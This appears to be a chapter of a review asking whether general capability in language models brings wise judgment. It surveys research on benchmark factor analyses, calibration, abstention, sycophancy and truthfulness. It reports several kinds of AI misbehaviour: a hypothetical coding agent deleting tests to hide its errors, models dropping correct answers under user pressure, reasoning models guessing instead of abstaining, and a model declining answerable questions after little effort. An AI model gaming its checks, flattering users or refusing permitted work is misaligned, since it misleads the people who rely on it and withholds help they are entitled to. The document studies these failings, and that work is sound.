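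Johnson and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that training usually rewards the output and not the reasoning, so a model could often imitate a wise person's decisions without learning why the person chose one strategy over another. The second is that models write token by token without explicit planning. They also suspect that people learn their rules of thumb from experience, but that human metacognition is mostly a product of evolution. If so, trying to give a model human metacognition through more text might be futile.

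The analogy with evolution is the weakest part of this case, and Johnson and colleagues present it only as a starting point. A network begins with random connections, and pretraining shapes almost everything about it, so pretraining may correspond to some of what evolution did for people as well as to individual learning.

The point about imitation is stronger, but it matters only if imitation eventually fails, because a model that made the same choices as a wise person in every situation would be wise for all practical purposes. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) considers the objection that wisdom is simply what a sufficiently intelligent system does, and replies that a model trained on human deliberation may acquire patterns that look wise but do not carry over to unfamiliar cases. The paper's main example is a hypothetical coding agent that is told to clean up a codebase and deletes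 the tests that would reveal its errors. A defender of the pretraining argument can answer that the training text contains many warnings against deleting tests. The disagreement is then about whether the model applies those warnings when nobody asks for advice about tests.

### Which failings have newer models outgrown?

Most of the evidence that Johnson and colleagues cite for these failings dates from 2024, although they last revised their preprint in December 2025. Their argument about token-by-token writing is much weaker now that developers train many models to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Such a model can draft a plan, reread it, find an error and start again, because each new token depends on everything written so far. Johnson and colleagues themselves describe methods that let a model backtrack or compare several lines of reasoning.

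This does not fully answer them, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the model's conclusion. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations did not match their underlying reasoning. Longer reasoning also helps most where developers can check the final answer, as in mathematics. Willa's problem has no answer they can check, so the objection that training rewards pleasing outputs still applies.

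Language models also still make up answers, at least in some cases. *Doctor Fry's test*, an informal test on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked leading models about the cricketing record of a Doctor Fry. The author judged their answers more misleading than a toddler's blank stare would have been. Asking for epistemic humility made little difference for most of the models, which shows that such requests do not reliably produce it, though a single trick question cannot show how common the problem is.

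Other prompts work better. Johnson and colleagues report that asking a model "could you be wrong?" leads it to mention possible errors and biases it had left out. This resembles the self-distancing experiments, in which a short instruction led people to use an ability they already had. When such a prompt helps, the model could have given the wiser answer but did not by default.

Johnson and colleagues propose training models directly to choose the right strategy. A developer could first teach a model to recognize when humility is called for and then to act humbly. Alternatively, the model could state both its strategy and its answer, and earn a reward only if both were right. In a case like Daphne's, a model that relied on its own judgment and happened to reach the correct diagnosis would earn no reward, because it should have consulted the colleague.

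More speculative proposals would change the system itself. It could pause and re-evaluate its reasoning whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold, or give less weight to sources that had led it into error. Another module, or a rival model, could challenge its reasoning.

These remedies are proposals, and a model trained with the combined reward could learn to name the strategy that the judges prefer while reaching its answer in some other way. The method also depends on the judgment of the people who write the training cases, because they must decide which strategy was right.

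### Folly and gaps in the written record

Much human writing merely sounds wise. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) asked models to rate how profound statements were, including impressive-sounding nonsense such as "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity." The models' ratings were too high. Current models may be harder to fool, but the result shows why training on a lot of text does not guarantee good judgment about it. A defender of the view that training gives wisdom by default can reply that people also grow up surrounded by bad advice, and that human writing includes criticism of folly.

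A deeper problem is that some of what wise people know may never be written down. Sternberg defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody explicitly teaches. When Leslie Farber interrupted the lifeless professor after 20 minutes, his wisdom lay partly in the timing. A transcript of the evening would include Farber's question but not the pauses and facial expressions that prompted it. Novels and memoirs describe such cues, but only the ones the writer noticed.

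Advice columns also seldom report what happened to the people who followed the advice, so a model trained on them learns what columnists recommend but gets much less evidence of what works. Biographies and case histories provide some of that evidence. Still, a model could match the best columnists and share all their mistakes, and raters who admire those columnists would not notice.

### The same doubts about human tests

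Most of these objections apply equally to the Berlin interview and other performance measures for people. If a high score is good evidence of wisdom in a person, it seems unfair to dismiss a model's similar performance because the model produced only text.

There are two reasons to treat human and model scores differently. People have rarely read the scoring criteria, whereas a model's training data probably includes both the criteria and examples of good answers. Researchers have also checked human scores against evidence outside the test, such as whether other people nominate the test-taker as wise. In people, good answers usually come with other qualities, such as concern for others, so a person who scores well may have those qualities too. Nobody knows whether the same is true of language models.

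A test for models therefore has to rely less on a single well-phrased answer. Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes changing the situation partway through a conversation. The model should revise its recommendation if an audit reveals a new risk, but not if the user merely insists more strongly. A model gets no credit for sticking to a recommendation that was bad from the start.

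Piran has not yet validated the test, and calls it an open question whether its scores would predict good decisions better than a model's general capability does. Answering that question would require testing many model families. In a simplified simulation, a modest improvement in prediction was detectable only 51% of the time with eight families and 74% with twelve.

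## Whether judgment scores follow general capability across language models

If general capability brings good judgment, the language models that score highest on mathematics, coding and knowledge should also score highest on tests of judgment. Researchers can check this by computing correlations across models, much as psychologists computed them across people to see whether IQ predicts wisdom. So far, the results depend on what the test measures. More capable models are better at recognizing moral considerations and avoiding popular misconceptions. But in the most extensive study of this kind, they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and only slightly better at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

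### Extracting a general factor

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A researcher standardizes each column, so that each score is expressed as the number of standard deviations from the benchmark's average. She then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise she could increase the variation just by choosing larger weights. This weighted sum is the first principal component. If scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together, it captures most of the differences between models.

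In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran a principal component analysis on the standardized scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component explained 90% of the total variance. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have explained close to 20% in a large sample.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates what tests share from what is specific to each. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives the version with a single general factor, in which a model's score on a test item is

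score = loading × general factor + residual

If the scores and the factor are standardized, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. A judgment test with a loading of 0.9 shares 81% of its variance with general capability, so it adds little to a capability score, while one with a loading of 0.3 shares only 9%. A low loading alone does not show that a test measures a separate ability, because a test scored by coin flips would also have a loading of about zero.

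### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis can test whether one scale is enough to describe language models' capabilities, which Epoch AI's capability index cannot do because it puts all models on one scale by design. In an early factor analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next words of a text). They concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". However, the 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. If every pair of tasks correlated at that level, a single component would account for (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58% of the variance. The three factors are therefore compatible with a general factor above them, just as fluid and crystallized intelligence are compatible with g.

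Later studies with more models report a dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one in public test results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the first principal component as a capability score.

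| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that three components explain about 97% of the variance in benchmark scores. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

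The factor may be getting weaker as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, far too few to establish a decline.

### Why a correlation across models means less

In people, g accounts for about 40% of the variance. The general factor seems stronger in language models, but the samples are not comparable. Shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 3 to 16, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but they are barely correlated among ten-year-olds. A typical sample of language models resembles the mixed-age group.

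The models that Burnell and colleagues analyzed ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in a network), a 1,300-fold difference. Human adults have no comparable range. Suppose that size accounts for 80% of the variance in both a capability score and a judgment score, and that the two scores correlate at only 0.20 among models of the same size. The correlation across all models would then be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.84. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that capability and judgment are nearly the same thing.

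*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that earlier factor analyses made this kind of mistake, and that the general factor they extracted was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns analyzed results from a public leaderboard with a statistical model that lets size influence several capabilities. This model fit the data better, and the dominant factor disappeared.

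Release dates create a similar problem, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, so general progress over time is not the whole explanation. But the correction does not remove the effect of size, because models released on the same date can differ in size. Two models in Burnell and colleagues' sample share a name and release date but have 6.7 billion and 530 billion parameters.

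Many models are also closely related, because one developer may release the same design in several sizes and other people then publish hundreds of slightly altered copies. Counting each copy as a separate case overstates the amount of independent evidence. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, and their results were very similar under looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415. But even the strictest rule compared only names, parameter counts and scores, so many of the 591 probably still share an original model with others in the set.

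Finally, models can resemble one another for reasons other than a shared ability. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping text and work to improve scores on known benchmarks. The companies that spend most on capability may also spend most on training their models to behave well, which would make capability and judgment correlate even if neither produces the other. This is a serious problem for the by-product view that capability brings wisdom without separate effort, because a high correlation cannot show that no such effort was made.

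In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject the idea that one underlying trait explains success on benchmarks. They show that models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. In their view, a general model is just one that does well on many tasks. If they are right, a correlation between capability and judgment scores does not identify a common cause.

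A high correlation across models of such different sizes and release dates is evidence that capability and judgment have so far grown together as models have developed. It is weaker evidence about whether two equally advanced models could differ in judgment.

### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues examined whether tests that developers present as measures of AI safety really measure capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Several of the tests measure something close to judgment, so the paper's findings are also relevant to wisdom.

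Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then scored the same models on each safety test, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer behavior. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68 among the chat models.

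| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides similarly for different social groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
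| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores correlate so strongly with capability that they measure little else. In Burnell and colleagues' earlier data, TruthfulQA was also among the tasks most closely tied to their reasoning factor. If wisdom consisted of knowing what people consider right and not believing popular errors, these results would favor the by-product view.

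The last two tests measure what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge of ethics may follow capability while ethical tendencies may not, although they warn that the relationship still has to be measured for each new test. People can also know what is right without doing it. Mark, who took a widow's savings, would easily give the correct answer on a test that asked whether theft is wrong.

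The negative correlation means that the more capable models in this sample were more sycophantic, which is the opposite of what the by-product view predicts. Post-training, in which human raters may reward agreement, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) in the base models, which had not gone through the chat models' post-training.

The result for MACHIAVELLI is less certain. Models differed little in their scores, and with only 26 of them, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with anything from about −0.14 to −0.74. Even that range assumes the models are independent, which they are not. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models, so current ones might show a different pattern.

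Small differences in a test can change whether its scores follow capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that the text clearly answers and others where the text is ambiguous and a model may fall back on a stereotype. Scores correlated with capability at 0.77 on the clear questions and −0.37 on the ambiguous ones. The clear questions mainly test reading comprehension, while doing well on the ambiguous ones requires noticing that the text does not contain enough information, which is closer to what wisdom researchers care about.

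### Calibration and forecasting

The nearest standard measure of whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge is calibration. Whether calibration follows capability depends on how researchers score it. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on a knowledge test had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a direct measure of calibration error. (They reversed both measures, so that higher meant better.)

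The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. One is calibration error, the squared gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The other depends on how often it is right in the first place. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time, its score for that confidence is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Suppose that a modest model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. It is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.24, or 0.24. A stronger model is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99% sure. It scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The overconfident model wins easily, although the modest one has a better sense of its own limits.

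The AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench scores models on questions about events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorized the answers. Such contests rank entrants by overall accuracy, so a model can rise by knowing more about the world without becoming better calibrated. If capable models forecast well enough to compete with superforecasters, that supports the by-product view for the part of wisdom that consists of accurate beliefs. It provides little evidence about calibration unless the organizers report calibration error separately.

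The correlation of 0.20 is uncertain because it comes from only 26 models, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.55. Even 0.55 is well below 0.96, so a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it identifies its likely errors.

### A benchmark of rationality

The thinnest definition of wisdom is having accurate beliefs and choosing effective means to one's goals. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on something close to this. The benchmark covers psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behavior.

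Scores in different domains mostly correlated positively, and larger models were generally more rational. Models that reasoned well also tended to make rational choices, though GPT-3.5 reasoned well but chose poorly. The domain scores thus closely resemble capability benchmark scores. The clearest exception was a set of questionnaires about managing emotions and enjoying hard thinking, which correlated much less with everything else. Glück and Weststrate count similar qualities among the noncognitive components of wisdom, so the low correlations would be interesting if the scores came from behavior rather than questionnaires.

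These judgment scores come from questionnaires on which the models rate themselves. Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking. In a comparison of six newer models, five scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the human average of 0.72, and the sixth scored 0.79. Because the models differ so little on this measure, it is unlikely to correlate strongly with other measures. The cognitive reflection test had the same problem in that comparison, since all six models answered every question correctly, while people averaged 0.21.

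Some of the scoring also conflicts with common ideas of wisdom. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Zhou and colleagues score betrayal as rational here because it is the standard choice in game theory. When the game is repeated with no fixed end, they reward cooperation. Both rules can be justified by game theory, but a model that always looked for an arrangement good for both sides would lose points in the one-shot game, even though looking for such arrangements counts toward wise reasoning.

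Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did not always do better. In cognitive science, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.77 and GPT-4o scored 0.68, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.75, below the 0.79 of its ordinary model V3. Because the scores combine accuracy with self-ratings, they are weak evidence that gains in reasoning improve rationality inconsistently.

### Holding capability fixed

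Scores on two judgment tests could both follow capability and still have something else in common. A partial correlation can detect this by removing the effect of capability, as it removed the effect of age from the Michigan results.

Suppose that one test measures the quality of a model's advice and another measures whether it admits ignorance. In this made-up example, the two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.85 and 0.80 with capability. If capability were the only thing they shared, their correlation would be 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The actual correlation is 0.12 higher. To express this excess as a correlation, a researcher divides it by the variation that capability leaves unexplained:

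(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.38

Among equally capable models, those that gave better advice would also tend to admit ignorance more readily. One would expect this if both tests measured a form of wisdom separate from capability, but there are other explanations.

The capability score might contain measurement error, so controlling for it might not fully control for capability. The corrected partial correlation would be only 0.19 if the score's reliability were 0.90, and zero if it were 0.85. An ordinary amount of measurement error could therefore explain a partial correlation that looks substantial.

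The two tests might also share a method. If the same AI judge scored both and preferred long answers, wordy models would do well on both. In Krakauer's data, scores on school arithmetic and programming still correlated at 0.53 after he removed the first component, and the cause is similarly ambiguous. He interprets the correlation as a shared skill at carrying out procedures step by step, which is plausible, but that skill isn't wisdom.

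Another possible explanation for the correlation is that some developers deliberately train for both advice and humility. This would support the separate-capacity view, because it would mean that post-training can improve a model's judgment without making the model more capable overall. Only an experiment could confirm this.

With 26 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.38 could also be due to chance, since it is compatible with true values from about −0.02 to 0.67. A researcher would need roughly 53 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Models from the same family are not independent, so she would need many more than 53 in total.

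If capability scores explained all the differences in judgment scores between models, that would not prove the by-product view either. Good judgment might itself raise a model's capability scores, for example by leading it to check a doubtful answer. Controlling for capability would then remove part of judgment too, much as controlling for creativity hid part of the effect of intelligence in the Berlin study.

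None of these analyses includes Piran's proposed test or the two measures that come closest to measuring wisdom in people, the Berlin criteria and Grossmann's six dimensions of wise reasoning. How these measures correlate with general capability in language models therefore remains unknown. The closest substitutes each cover only part of wisdom: ETHICS covers moral knowledge, the sycophancy test covers one way of giving in to a user, and calibration error covers confidence on questions with an answer key.

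## How wisdom-related behavior changes with model size and training

Models from different developers differ in size, data and training, so a correlation between capability and judgment could have many causes. Comparisons within a model family hold more of these factors fixed, because one developer builds all the models in a family to a similar design, usually from similar data. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

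Some developers also publish a model after each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns to give answers that people or other models rate higher. In reasoning training, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps and earns a reward if the final answer is correct.

Comparing models of different sizes helps test whether judgment and capability develop separately as models grow. Comparing a model before and after a training stage is closer to an experiment, and helps test whether training can change one without the other. Neither comparison is perfectly controlled, since larger models may get different post-training and many developers keep their training details secret.

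### Calibration

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. A researcher sorts a model's answers by confidence, divides them into ten groups of equal size, and finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the proportion of right answers. If the model averages 90% confidence in one group and 75% of those answers are right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average of the ten gaps.

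*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the study compared the probabilities a model gave to options with how often options given those probabilities were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size in almost all cases. Each model also answered questions and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and the gap grew with model size.

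These results favor the by-product view, because the models had learned only to predict text. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and its calibration became much worse.

Preference training also made the models look badly overconfident. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, a number called the temperature, largely fixed this, and the same temperature worked on three different tests. On a question with two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to about 86%. The models had exaggerated their confidence in a regular way, so their confidence still indicated which answers to trust.

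Later evidence suggests that larger models are better calibrated because they make fewer mistakes, not because they state lower confidence. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the larger versions in every model family it tested were more accurate and better calibrated, but the median confidence that models stated with their answers stayed between 80% and 100% at every size. At a stated confidence of 90%, a model that is right half the time is off by 40 points, while one that is right 80% of the time is off by 10.

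Its calibration should then be worse on questions that mislead it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on a science test (a temperature of 0.97) but a large one on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions (a temperature of 8.94). This is consistent with the earlier findings, which used the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence. A larger model may contain better information about its own reliability and still fail to put it into words.

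Size helps even less when models write freely. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain base models are about the text they generate with how badly they predict human writing. The two would match in a perfectly calibrated model. The mismatch shrinks so slowly that reducing it tenfold would require a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

### Declining to answer when information is missing

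A dog's owner might tell a chatbot that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A wise adviser would ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked, because they lack a key detail, have a false premise or have no known answer. Its main measure is recall, the proportion of these questions on which a model abstains, or avoids a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for details.

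Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining when they should. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Higher accuracy did not reliably help either. More accurate models abstained more often on arithmetic problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining when they should. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained, was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, the fields that reasoning training targets. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made it more accurate but left its abstention unchanged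 or worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Another language model judged which responses counted as abstaining, and it was right in 88% of the cases people checked, so small differences between models are unreliable.

The usual reward in reasoning training may explain the decline. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training on this reward teaches a model to guess. Results from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version after each training stage, fit this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not where the context lacked key details. Abstention then got worse in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program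 verifies as correct.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it is not. The weakness remained in newer open models a year later. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models' performance dropped more between answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasoning models noticed that information was missing within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but kept going.

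Current frontier models do better on at least one small test. *EarthRecord* (2026) includes 12 satellite-image questions with too little evidence to answer, and each model attempted each one three times. Ten models declined to answer in at least 30 of their 36 attempts, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5.

Models can also decline too often. On 41 other questions, which had answers but required a map, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol declined in 8.1% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 46.3%. From the percentages, one can work out how the 123 attempts by each model ended:

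| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave 27 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true in medicine but not in a quiz. When GPT-6.1 Sol declined questions that had answers, it had usually made only a few tool calls and mostly hadn't looked at an image, so these refusals look more like stopping early than accurate judgments of what it could answer.

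### Sycophancy

Researchers measure sycophancy by checking whether an answer shifts toward what the user seems to believe or want. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes two early studies. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whether five AI assistants matched users' views, gave in to users' claims about facts, or copied users' mistakes.

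Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in base models as well as in preference-trained ones, and preference training neither added to it nor removed it, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Many researchers nonetheless blame preference training for sycophancy.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer, which depends on two things. One is the model's lead, or how strongly it favors the right answer over the wrong one. The other is the push, or how far the user's claim moves it. The model switches to the wrong answer only if the push exceeds the lead:

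lead = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 20%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The right answer's lead, measured in natural log-odds, is 1.4 in the first model and 4.6 in the second. If a user's false claim lowers both leads by 2, the first model switches to the wrong answer and the second does not. The second model keeps its answer only because it started with a larger lead, and it is no better at judging whether the user is right.

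*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured lead and push in 56 open models with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each model, it used only questions that the model got right without pressure. Across all models, a false claim from an expert changed 55% of answers. A user's false belief changed 17% of answers if the user was very unsure and 47% if very sure.

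Larger post-trained models switched less often than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among base models. On identical questions, post-training reduced switching from 23.3% to 16.3% on average, though some models with 4 billion parameters or fewer switched much more often after it. The average reduction came mainly from a larger lead. At a given level of confidence, post-training did not make models detectably harder to push, although larger post-trained models were pushed less than smaller ones.

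Given this finding, two parts of wisdom may conflict. Training that reduces overconfidence would also reduce a model's lead, which could make the model easier to talk out of a right answer. De Marez and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it.

Yao and colleagues compared how 13 versions of five model lineages, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, responded to a user's objection before and after post-training. When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their right answers. Every post-trained version gave up right answers more often than its base model did, even when the right answer's lead over the alternatives was equally large in both. On the fifth of questions where this lead was largest, the released models still gave up between 6% and 52% of their right answers.

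Post-trained models switched even more often when the user named a wrong alternative. If the user said "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers. A wise person gives way more readily when she is unsure, but most of these models gave up confident answers almost as easily as doubtful ones. The exception was Qwen2.5, which nearly always switched when its original answer had the smallest lead but only about a quarter of the time when the lead was largest, so post-training doesn't have to make models agree indiscriminately.

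Other evidence suggests that size is not enough. In *SyPS* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely in how much social cues in a prompt affected them, although the largest model tested, with 70 billion, was affected least. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found more sycophancy in stronger models on hard arithmetic problems. In the eight failures it traced, the model's reasoning typically reached the right answer and identified the user's hint as wrong, but the model still gave the hint as its final answer. Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can be sycophantic even when it can solve the problem.

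Both training and prompting can help. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. Sycophancy fell almost to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. As in the self-distancing experiments with people, changing the viewpoint brought out an existing ability.

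### Truthfulness about common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

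This is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. Lin and colleagues argue that a model that better predicts human writing also reproduces popular errors more faithfully. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so they had learned more facts but also repeated more myths. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining brings wisdom by default.

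The test put large models at a disadvantage in two ways. It counts answers such as "No comment" as truthful, which favors small models that say little. Lin and colleagues also kept 437 of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model had failed them. However, larger models also did worse when choosing between prewritten answers, and the trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, another model family that was not used to select the questions.

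The trend did not last. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found no decline with size on TruthfulQA when their models could see lettered options before choosing. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again in still larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven tasks showed a steady decline.

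In the 2026 study of stated confidence, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with size in every family, and only the models with fewer than a billion parameters did worse than guessing. Size may not explain the whole increase, because the questions have been public since 2021 and newer models may have seen the answers in training. Post-training also changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 17 points in Yao and colleagues' models, but it changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test by only a few points.

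*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which another form of inverse scaling appears, with models becoming less accurate the longer they reason. To benefit from being able to reason for longer, a model must also be able to tell when to stop.

### Training one behavior directly

The most direct test of separability is to train a single behavior and check whether general ability stays the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this for abstention with four reasoning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that lacked information, and used the reward

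0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

where a is 1 if the model responds correctly, by answering or abstaining as appropriate, and 0 if it does not. The reasoning has n sentences, and the model first notes that information is missing in sentence k. A model that notices this in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then rightly abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6 instead, it earns about 0.92.

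Recall on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 3 points, and scores on other reasoning benchmarks stayed about the same. A simpler reward for correct responses alone also improved abstention, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Reasoning training need not make models worse at abstaining if it includes unanswerable questions and rewards models for identifying them.

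This is good evidence that an intervention can separate abstention from general capability, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence that the models became wiser in general, because the training and test questions, though different, came from the same two benchmarks, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

Such learning can be limited. In an earlier experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions. Given one question it could answer and one it could not, the model rated the first higher 86% of the time for trivia, but only 62% of the time for school mathematics problems, where chance would be 50%. Self-knowledge transferred better after broader training. When the model was trained on three more kinds of task, none of which included the school mathematics problems, the figure for those problems rose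 to 75%.

These results do not fully support either view. Increasing size alone improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, but truthfulness about misconceptions got worse with size before it recovered. Abstention barely improved with size. Reasoning training made it worse, and targeted training reversed much of that decline. Larger post-trained models were better at resisting false claims in questions, but post-training also made models give in when users objected, and only some training methods limited this.

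The by-product view fits the evidence best where good judgment mostly means being right more often, as in rejecting a myth, and worst where a model has to withhold an answer or disagree with a user. In the second kind of case, the model often has the information it needs, but whether it acts on it depends largely on what its training rewarded.

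## Conduct of deployed AI systems as evidence about their judgment

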